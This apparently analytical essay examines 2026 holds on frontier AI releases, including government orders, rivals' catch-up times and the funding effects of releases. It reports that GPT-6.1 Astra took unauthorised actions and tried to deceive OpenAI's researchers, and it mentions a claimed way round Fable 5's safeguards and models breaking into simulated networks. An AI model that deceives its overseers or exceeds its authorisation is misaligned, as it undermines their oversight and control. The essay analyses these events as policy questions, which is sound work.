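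Eleven of the organisations joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for this defensive work. They included Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, and all three companies build their own AI models. Some competitors therefore had access to the model despite the hold, although for security work and not for AI research.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release models with similar abilities, but on some tests a rival model reached a similar level after 16 days.

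#### How far ahead it was

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. It found Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, and about seven months ahead of the trend, meaning that the best models would have reached this level in about November had they kept improving at their earlier rate. Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of publicly catalogued flaws jumped after Project Glasswing began, but so did spending on the search for them.

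The UK's AI Security Institute tests a broader set of skills in its cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute also used to test open-weight models. The model starts without a password and has to reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly.

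OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, and a week later the institute reported that the model had completed the same range in two of ten attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 also passed 71.4 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4. One extra success on the range means almost nothing, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

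Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded in early May that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. This is true for the institute's tests, but Epoch's later review still found a clear lead in exploits. A model could succeed on the institute's ranges, which are small networks with nobody defending them, and still fail at the hardest exploits, which have to defeat software that its makers have spent years protecting.

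#### How long rivals took

| Developer | What it matched | First model known to do so | Days after the announcement | Days after first internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | UK expert tasks and "The Last Ones" | GPT-5.5 | 16 | 58 |
| Z.ai (open-weight) | Exploits, nearly | GLM-5.3 | up to 136 | up to 178 |
| OpenAI | Exploits | GPT-6 Astra | up to 149 | up to 191 |
| Google | General capability on the ECI | Gemini 4 Argon | up to 176 | up to 218 |

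The entry for OpenAI's exploits is an upper limit. GPT-5.6 may have brought OpenAI level in the summer, but in OpenAI's own tests it did much worse than GPT-6 Astra, which got a perfect score on a benchmark of exploit writing. OpenAI suspected some of the answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently published flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

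The evidence for GLM-5.3's near match is Anthropic's own statement in October, reported in The Next Web's *Dario Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back for four months for safety* (2026). Anthropic has a motive to overstate the match because it wants people to take Chinese models seriously, but the statement also makes its own hold look less useful, which is a reason to believe it. GLM-5.3 scores a little below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, so it may be relatively good at exploits and weaker elsewhere.

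No open-weight model seems to have matched Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" nearly as soon. GLM-5.2 came out ten weeks after the announcement and got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had. In late June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones. That is hard to reconcile with the British results or with CAISI's judgment that GLM-5.2 was well below the best closed models. Easier tasks in those two evaluations could explain the difference, because any good model gets most of them right.

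Google is the hardest to place because Digital Watch lists hacking scores only for Anthropic and OpenAI models. The table therefore compares Google's models with Mythos Preview on general capability, using scaling01's estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview. Google's date in the table is when its partners received Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166, but a smaller Google model could have reached Mythos Preview's level earlier.

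#### Whether rivals needed the model

OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview, because a frontier model takes months to train and Axios was already reporting on the day of Anthropic's announcement that OpenAI was finalising something similar. OpenAI did its own work without access to Mythos Preview, like Lab B in the simplest version of the two-lab example. This is the best single piece of evidence that holding back a model does little to slow the nearest American rival.

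The evidence is weaker for Z.ai. GLM-5.3 came out about ten weeks after Fable 5, and the US agencies accuse Z.ai of collecting answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus on a huge scale. Z.ai could have learned from several released models that were nearly as good, so its progress is little evidence of how it would have done if every American company had held back.

Anthropic kept improving the model, the world's most capable at hacking, while withholding it. By May it had given the UK's AI Security Institute a newer version, which the institute reports completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three. That rise could be luck, since two equally skilled versions would show one that large about one time in five. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model tested before, including GPT-5.5, had completed.

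Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June to release the model. The lead it gave up was in the market, since its staff had the model throughout the wait. OpenAI probably needed most of the summer to catch up on exploits.

The delay was only partly Anthropic's choice. In the spring the White House opposed plans to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that TechYes relays. It is unclear how much sooner Anthropic would have widened access without that opposition.

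### Two holds imposed from outside

A company that holds back a model voluntarily also chooses the timing. It can do so when rivals are far behind and waiting would do it little harm, or when the product needs a few more weeks of work anyway. It can also describe a decision it would have made regardless as a hold. Graham told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make that version of Mythos generally available. If so, part of the hold was an ordinary decision to sell the next version instead.

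A government order removes most of these problems. The company had wanted to sell the model on that date, so the delay is real and its length is easy to measure. The timing of the order also doesn't depend on how the company's research is going. Officials still single out strong models, so the choice isn't random, but it is closer to an experiment than any hold the companies chose themselves.

#### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

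Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners on 9 June. On 12 June it received a government directive that barred any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. US export law can treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they can determine their users' nationalities.

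Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders had only Anthropic's side of the technical argument.

Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reports. The department dropped the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, and customers could use Fable 5 again on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department.

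#### The request on GPT-5.6

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of trusted partners first, with officials approving access "customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science offices.

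Letting officials choose GPT-5.6's first customers went further than the executive order President Trump had signed at the start of the month. Under that order, as Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes it, companies could volunteer to let agencies examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before its first release to partners. The order had no provision for officials to choose the customers. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, about two weeks after the first approved customers got it.

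#### What the June holds show

The public frontier was set back for 19 days, which none of the voluntary holds did. With Fable 5 gone, the best model on sale was GPT-5.5 Pro, from April. It scores 161.7 on the ECI against Fable 5's 162.5, a gap of about three weeks' progress and well within the margin of error. Most customers who switched would have lost little general capability, although Fable 5 may have been much better at particular jobs.

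No American company overtook Anthropic during the suspension. GPT-5.6 was the model most likely to do it, but it never beat Fable 5's score, and the White House request kept it from most customers until Fable 5 was back. In the last week of June, neither leading company's newest model was generally available. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in those weeks, but it was still months behind. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that such restrictions endangered the American lead, but three weeks was too short for a Chinese company to close a gap of that size.

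The suspension also offers a rough test of how much followers depend on the newest American model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been available for only 18 days, three in June and 15 in July. Moonshot had hardly any time to learn from it, yet K3 matched Fable 5 on one test of writing low-level code and was less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index. If Moonshot learned from American models in building K3, it learned mostly from older ones. Some distillation from Fable 5 was possible, since MiniMax once redirected half its distillation traffic to a new Claude within 24 hours, but Moonshot would have had to collect the answers and train on them in the last two weeks before launch.

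The order could also have slowed Anthropic's research, because it covered the company's own foreign staff. When a developer chooses to hold back a model, its researchers can keep using it, but this order barred some of them from doing so. Other Claude models were exempt, so those researchers could still use an older one. Anthropic's next record-setting model, Fable 5.1, still scored slightly above the earlier trend. Losing all 18 days of research would have lowered its score by only about 0.7 points, so the result rules out a large setback but not a small one.

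### Astra, twice

OpenAI's next hold was its own decision. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI defines a critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. According to Axios, OpenAI's own preparedness framework required it to slow work on such a model until the right safeguards were in place.

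By 1 September further tests had removed the doubt, as Astra had broken into a well-protected browser and taken full control of an operating system through flaws it discovered itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company had used the time. In a test made up of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra now refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also slowed Astra's development during these weeks and restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, well before training stopped again in September.

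The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the first phase was limited to businesses, while TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that it was limited to vetted members of Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme. Users complained, and Altman apologised and promised wider access soon. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

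*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI launched Astra. Anthropic therefore held the ECI record for two days. If OpenAI had launched Astra in August, Fable 5.1 would never have been the best public model. But Astra probably wasn't ready on 7 August, when OpenAI was still calling it an upcoming model and its evaluations were a few days old. The delay was therefore probably shorter than 27 days, perhaps much shorter.

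#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The next version was due in October, but on 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back because of its researchers' concerns. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". As the model became more persistent at finishing tasks, it also took actions nobody had authorised. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive the company's researchers, and describes the launch as cancelled rather than delayed. "Cancelled" has proved more accurate, since the next Astra that OpenAI released was GPT-6.2.

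This hold probably kept OpenAI from taking the lead. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement, especially at working without help, so if it had launched in October, it might well have beaten the record of 169 shared by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Instead, the record stood for 67 days, until Anthropic's Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and it ranked second.

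It is also the hardest hold to distinguish from ordinary development. A model that deceives its developers and exceeds its instructions is faulty, and companies normally fix faults before selling a product. OpenAI's researchers still had the model and could learn from what had gone wrong, at least when the September stop to training allowed them to use it. The company may have spent most of the six or seven weeks between the announcement and GPT-6.2 on work it would have had to do anyway.

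### Anthropic's pause on general releases

On 30 November Amodei disclosed two separate delays. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models. It had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and this hold had delayed some launches (The Next Web, *Anthropic delays its next model*, 2026).

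Press reports, such as *Anthropic hits pause on its next AI model to improve safety* (Nolan, 2026), conflated the later training date with a pause in release. During the hold, Anthropic's staff can keep using models the company has finished but not released, although its new 14-day rule delays their use in capability research.

The pause must be fairly recent, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November. No rival had matched that model by early December, so Anthropic was holding back while in the lead. It can wait a while without losing customers to a better model. Judging by how long rivals have recently taken to catch up, the lead will probably last weeks rather than many months.

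### Chip shortages and publicity

Some people doubt that safety was the real reason for these holds. By August, Siegler was listing a shortage of computing power among the possible causes of the quiet summer. Mythos Preview was larger than its predecessors, so it needed more chips for each customer. The blogger Zvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model's gains were roughly in line with the trend, given its size and the time that had passed.

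A chip shortage could explain part of the wait between April and June. Anthropic might have needed those two months to install enough chips to serve a model of this size to everyone. The $100 million of free use that it offered its security partners doesn't rule out a shortage, because that is about 1 percent of what the company spent on computing in the first half of the year.

But a chip shortage doesn't explain these events well. A company short of chips would raise the price or limit how much each customer can use. Anthropic and OpenAI instead restricted who could use the models and for what, and after launch they kept blocking hacking requests while serving everything else, which saves very few chips. In August OpenAI also halted some of its internal work with Astra, which a lack of chips for customers wouldn't have required. A shortage at Anthropic also can't explain the government's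 orders in June.

Some researchers had already dismissed the GPT-2 hold as a publicity stunt. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes an early reaction that Mythos "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not check the results. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, gave a 50 percent chance that they had been overstated.

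Outsiders have since been able to check much of this. The UK institute found that Mythos Preview could do things no earlier model had done, and Epoch found that it had a real lead in exploits. The capability and the risk were both genuine, but Anthropic greatly overestimated how long its lead would last, which made the model sound more extraordinary than it was.

Companies can still benefit from a hold. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning Amodei announced the November delays. One morning's trading is weak evidence of a motive, especially since rumours of a breakthrough against encryption had circulated all weekend and could also have moved the price. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have also acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI lost first place in the autumn as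 a result of slowing down.

A rival can't learn from a model it can't use, whether the developer withheld it out of fear, for publicity or for lack of chips. In judging whether a hold slowed AI progress, the motive matters mainly for working out what would have happened without the hold. A company that couldn't have served the model in April, or never meant to sell it, didn't delay anything by announcing a hold.

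### What changed

The holds affected public access most. The next table gives the longest time that each finished hold could plausibly have delayed public access to a given level of capability. For Mythos Preview, the delay is counted from first internal use, which overstates it because Anthropic would have needed some weeks of testing anyway.

| Hold | Longest plausible public wait | What ended it |
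|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, general hacking skill | 8 weeks | GPT-5.5 |
| Mythos Preview, writing exploits | 6 months | GLM-5.3 |
| Fable 5 | 19 days | The government lifted its order |
| GPT-5.6 | about 1 week | Fable 5 returned |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 weeks | OpenAI released it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 6 weeks | Fable 5.2 |

For general capability, the waits match the two to eight weeks by which American rivals usually trail each other. The exception is the six-month wait for the ability that Anthropic most wanted to keep from the public. That wait ended when a Chinese company published a model that anyone can download and run without Anthropic's safeguards.

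Despite its hold on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took the public lead from Anthropic in September. Anthropic regained it in November, after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. The June orders didn't change the leader because they applied to both companies at nearly the same time.

There is no sign that any of these holds by itself slowed the technical frontier. Anthropic improved Mythos Preview while withholding it, and by August was using even stronger models. That month, Axios wrote of the two leading companies that "neither is stopping". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, when four of the six holds took place or ended. Work on the next model did slow down at OpenAI in August and September, but the company had also stopped some of its training.

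## Whether releases bring in money that speeds progress

None of the 2026 holds visibly delayed the next model, but a release can also affect progress over the following years, because it attracts customers, investors and new competitors, whose money pays for chips and researchers. If a hold interrupted that funding, the effect on AI progress might not appear until long after the hold ended.

### Investment before and after ChatGPT

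ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is the clearest case of a release that brought money into the field. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the launch set off the boom in AI computing, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that data-centre spending had ballooned since the launch.

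The earlier capital spending figures below come from Voronoi and cover Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The later ones come from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* and also include Oracle. The company counts are Stanford's, as quoted in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
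|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by large technology companies | up about 32% a year from 2015, to $94 billion in 2020 | up about 70% a year since March 2023, to nearly $500 billion in 2025 |
| Newly funded AI companies | 1,876 in 2021, 1,601 in 2022 | 1,891 in 2023, 2,049 in 2024 |
| Computing power used to train frontier models | up 5.3-fold a year from 2010 | no clear change by May 2024 |

Investors put $65 billion into AI companies in 2023, $114 billion in 2024 and $211 billion in 2025, according to TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026). At first this money went more into bigger deals than into new companies. Investors backed less than 1 percent more new companies in 2023 than in 2021, and the number didn't rise sharply until 2025, when it grew 71 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Most of these companies don't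 train frontier models, but xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which all started in 2023, have since built models close to the frontier. The timing suggests that ChatGPT encouraged their founders, though they may have had other reasons.

ChatGPT's effect on training compute is much harder to see. Epoch AI checked whether growth in training compute had jumped or accelerated, and found that steady growth fitted the data about as well as either, although it couldn't rule out an acceleration. Training compute grows 5.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every five months. So even if ChatGPT had permanently doubled training compute, developers would have reached each level of compute only five months sooner.

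The data end 18 months after the launch, before much of the new money had been turned into working data centres. Comparing growth rates before and after the launch could also miss a large effect, because ChatGPT may have kept the old trend going. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the largest models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise about 80-fold in five years. A research budget could cover the early part of such a rise, but OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Without a popular product, training compute would probably have fallen below its old trend eventually.

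Other developments besides ChatGPT contributed to the 2023 boom. Epoch AI (2026) finds that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold that year, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since. GPT-4 came out that year, and Nvidia's new H100 chip led the increase. Much of the new capacity also went to other uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips, and the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half.

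### If ChatGPT had come later

In a 2023 exchange on the forum LessWrong, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued with a critic about how much an early product launch speeds up AI. The critic estimated that in only nine months, Anthropic's existence had brought transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) three to five months closer. Most of that estimate rested on a guess that competition from Anthropic had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier.

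Karnofsky thought it was a big leap to conclude that releasing a product some months earlier would make transformative AI arrive the same number of months earlier. He pointed out that changing the release dates of individual products would not have shifted other technological breakthroughs by as much. The critic replied that transformative AI would arrive at least that many months earlier, because an earlier launch brings investment, demand for chips and talented people into the field sooner, and the gains compound as better AI helps build the next AI. The critic also considered ChatGPT too important to compare with ordinary product launches.

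Karnofsky gave several reasons for disagreeing:

- Research would have continued if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back. The companies already at the frontier mattered most, and they had enough money to work at nearly full speed for the few months until GPT-4.
- GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and just as profitable without ChatGPT before it. If investors respond to what AI can do, the date of the first popular product matters little. If they need a certain amount of time after the first excitement, it matters more. Karnofsky expected the truth to lie in between.
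- Politicians would also have noticed AI later, so any regulation that slowed it might have come later too.
- Other releases would eventually have attracted the same money and people. Bringing all of that forward by three months shouldn't bring transformative AI forward by more than three.

Karnofsky added that he had worried more about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022. He thought one more release would add much less to it once ChatGPT was out.

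Epoch AI's figures on new chips allow a rough estimate of a delay's effect. Suppose OpenAI had launched ChatGPT three months later, and the surge in new capacity had started as much later. During those three months, additions would have grown at the later rate of 2.5-fold a year instead of sixfold. New capacity would then have been about 20 percent lower for roughly a year. If the speed of research depends on the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, research would have been about 10 percent slower during that year, which would have left the field a little over a month behind.

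This estimate is closer to Karnofsky's view than to the critic's. It probably overstates the effect of money, since it attributes the whole surge to ChatGPT and assumes that frontier research shared fully in the shortfall. But it leaves out the compounding that the critic stressed. If AI had already been speeding up its own development substantially in 2023, a lost month could have grown into a longer delay. The evidence that AI does this even in 2026 is mixed, so compounding is unlikely to have turned one month into three.

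Revenue since then also suggests that customers respond mainly to what the models can do. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, while demand for coding and for AI agents was growing fast. In the third quarter, revenue growth slowed to 45 percent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this partly to customers disliking several Claude models and being impressed by Astra.

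### Chips for customers or for research

Money from a release takes time to turn into working chips, but serving customers uses chips straight away. Holding back a release could therefore speed up research in the short run and slow it later. The size of the short-run gain depends on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

| Company and period | Share of computing spending that went to customers |
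|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at most 38% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% |

The OpenAI figure for 2024 comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that the company spent $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for users. It leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Gan takes the Anthropic figures from the company's accounts. They are upper limits and cover only paying customers. The rest includes use by free users and staff, as well as research. Epoch AI cites press reports of a similar split for 2025, with $2.7 billion for customers and $4.1 billion for training.

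If Anthropic's computing power is one "fungible pool", any chips freed by holding back a model could go to research. But Anthropic also says that customers have historically wanted more computing than it had, so customers would probably use most of those chips to run older Claude models. Anthropic would lose little revenue, at least until a competitor had a better model and enough chips to serve the customers who wanted to switch.

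Gan also concludes from the shortage that Anthropic must value an hour of research computing above the money customers would pay for it. Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab", and it apparently turns away sales to keep chips for research. Such a company doesn't need to hold back a release to give its researchers more chips, because it can limit sales even when its best model is public.

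Over a longer period, Anthropic's customers have paid it far more than it spent on computing to serve them. In the first half of 2026 they brought in $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), more than six times the cost of the computing they used, which was at most $2.4 billion. The rest of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill, mostly for research and development, came to at least $6.5 billion, compared with $4.1 billion for training in the whole of 2025.

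OpenAI's margin was much thinner. Between August and December 2025, it earned $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on computing for users, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?*. It therefore earned about $1.50 for every dollar it spent on that computing, before the costs of staff and research. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI if its computing figure includes free users.

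Serving customers takes chips from research at first, but the revenue pays for more chips later. For Anthropic, the later gain now looks much larger than the initial loss, provided there are chips to buy. Supply has tightened, and the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. When chips are scarce, some of the computing a company buys would otherwise have gone to other users, so total computing grows by less than the company's own.

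### Raising money without a product

Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without releasing a product, which suggests that developers don't always need releases to raise money. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the company in 2024 and planned to build superintelligent AI before selling anything. It raised $1 billion that September and had raised about $3 billion in total by April 2025, when investors valued it at about $32 billion.

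In an interview in late 2025, Sutskever argued that this money goes further than it seems to, because larger companies spend so much on serving customers. Those companies' spending only partly supports his argument. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 alone, and OpenAI's research computing probably cost around $8 billion, half of its $16 billion total reported in the press. Safe Superintelligence had to make $3 billion last for several years, while by the second quarter of 2026 the same amount would have paid for about seven weeks of Anthropic's computing.

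Investors will therefore fund a famous researcher without a product, but they give much more to companies with large sales. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, more than twenty times as much as Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025. When it announced the deal, Anthropic (2026) put its annualised revenue at over $47 billion and said it planned to use part of the money to expand its computing.

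Safe Superintelligence raised billions without releasing anything, but it benefited from other companies' releases, because its investors had already seen ChatGPT attract hundreds of millions of users. Its fundraising doesn't show whether investors would have paid if nobody had released anything.

Chinese developers show that a company can also stay close to the frontier on modest sales. The six leading ones earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But they can learn from frontier models, so they don't have to pay for all the same discoveries. A company trying to advance the frontier would need more money.

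### Short holds and lasting refusals

Almost all the evidence concerns short delays. A developer that delays one model for a few months still has older models to sell, and investors expect it to sell the new one soon. If it kept refusing to release new models, its sales would fall and investors would have little reason to put in more money.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a short hold does little financial damage. The company withheld Mythos Preview for most of the second quarter of 2026, then couldn't offer Fable 5 for most of the rest of the quarter because of the government's order. Yet its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. It might have earned more with Mythos on sale, but the hold clearly didn't leave it short of money.

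Anthropic could also have afforded a loss. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. If a three-month hold cost it a fifth of its $16.8 billion third-quarter revenue, it would lose about $3.4 billion, less than 3 percent of that reserve. Anthropic could buy the same chips out of savings, so it would lose far less than the sixth of its chips that would cancel a hold's modest gain in Gan's model.

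Most of the chips are already on order. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts, and Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of that, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Some deals are more flexible. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under agreements that run until May 2029, but either company can end them with 90 days' notice. On the whole, though, holding back releases for a few months would not stop new computing power from arriving.

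Some of the revenue that a company loses by holding back a release would go to its rivals, who would spend it on chips and researchers. When rivals are only weeks behind, a short hold by one American company shifts more money within the field than it takes out.

A lasting refusal to sell its best models would be very different for a company with Anthropic's commitments. The share sale in November was expected to raise about $100 billion, which, with its existing cash, could pay about half of what Anthropic owes under the contracts it can't cancel. Borrowing would also become harder. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes investors lending against Anthropic's promised payments for chips, with Broadcom agreeing to absorb part of the losses if the payments stop. Few would lend on those terms to a company that had stopped selling its best models.

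*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that so much capital is committed that companies can't slow down. This is convincing for longer delays but too strong for short ones, since both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted several in 2026. Anthropic's shares even rose on the morning it announced the November delays, less than two weeks after the shares began trading. Commercial pressure can also weaken restraint without ending it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic relaxed some safeguards in its September models after customers complained about refusals.

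How much a lasting refusal to release models would slow a lab's research depends on how many chips the lab keeps and how it uses them. By Gan's arrival-date formula, a lab that kept its present computing power but never added to it would need about 32 months to do what a growing lab does in 18. If it also stopped serving customers and used 95 percent of its chips for capability research, it would need about 23 months, so the extra research chips would make up for much of the lost growth but not all of it. A lab that couldn't afford to keep its present chips would fall further behind.

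No leading developer has tried this. Google's long refusal to release its chatbots comes closest, but Google had search revenue and could have paid for much more AI research than it did. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power and could pay for frontier research from advertising. If only OpenAI and Anthropic stopped releasing models, the loss of revenue could slow them badly, while two of their largest competitors would have as much money as before.

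## What informal norms of restraint have left behind

A company that refuses to release new models loses less if its competitors refuse too. Without a law, whether they do depends on what the companies promise each other and the public. Since 2023 they have made several promises about holding back. The exact wording matters because most later disputes were about what a company had promised.

### Anthropic and the frontier

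In March 2023, days before releasing Claude, Anthropic published the essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also wrote that it had delayed the first Claude, then begun offering it because the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

Both statements are about what Anthropic would publish or sell. Anthropic didn't promise to train weaker models than its rivals or always to release second, but many people came to believe it had made a similar promise. Some recalled staff telling investors and job candidates that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance" the frontier with a product launch. One person remembered an employee describing a plan to stay close enough to the frontier to keep the company's safety research relevant, but not to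 lead, because leading would speed up the race.

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 and announced that it "sets new industry benchmarks". People who had heard the earlier assurances accused the company of breaking its word. Its defenders replied that Claude 3 did little better than GPT-4 on most tests and worse than a version of GPT-4 from the previous November, so it hadn't meaningfully advanced anything. Some also thought that staff had talked about staying on the frontier, and that listeners had misremembered this as staying behind it.

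Even some of Anthropic's critics knew of no explicit public commitment. Still, so many people remembered a similar assurance that Anthropic staff probably did give one in private. It couldn't have restrained the company for long, because people had heard different versions and nobody could prove the company had broken it.

Keeping the promise would have had a limited effect. In the version most people recalled, Anthropic could train the world's best model, but whenever it did, it had to wait for a rival to catch up before selling it. At the pace of American competition in 2026, the public would have waited about two to six weeks longer for each of Anthropic's record-setting models. Anthropic's own research would have slowed only if the company had also avoided training models better than its rivals'.

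### The letter asking for six months

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI labs to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly.

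"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, called for a pause in training that would have left companies free to sell whatever they had already built. No leading developer announced such a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded xAI the same year.

OpenAI didn't release a better model than GPT-4 for about a year, while its competitors were catching up. It hadn't promised to wait, but an outsider looking only at its releases might have thought it had complied.

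In September 2026 Amodei wrote that pausing "made little sense back then", because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them for such risks would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria.

Amodei is probably right about the experiments. But the letter's signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, with outsiders checking that companies followed them. Amodei now proposes much the same thing, with outside evaluators working inside each company and common standards across the industry. The companies could have started writing rules and setting up inspections in 2023, since neither requires a dangerous model.

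### Promises with a way out

Anthropic made its most specific promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In that first version, Anthropic wrote that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

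Because the promise said "and/or", delaying a release might satisfy it even while training continued. The promise also didn't limit how fast Anthropic could go if safety work kept up.

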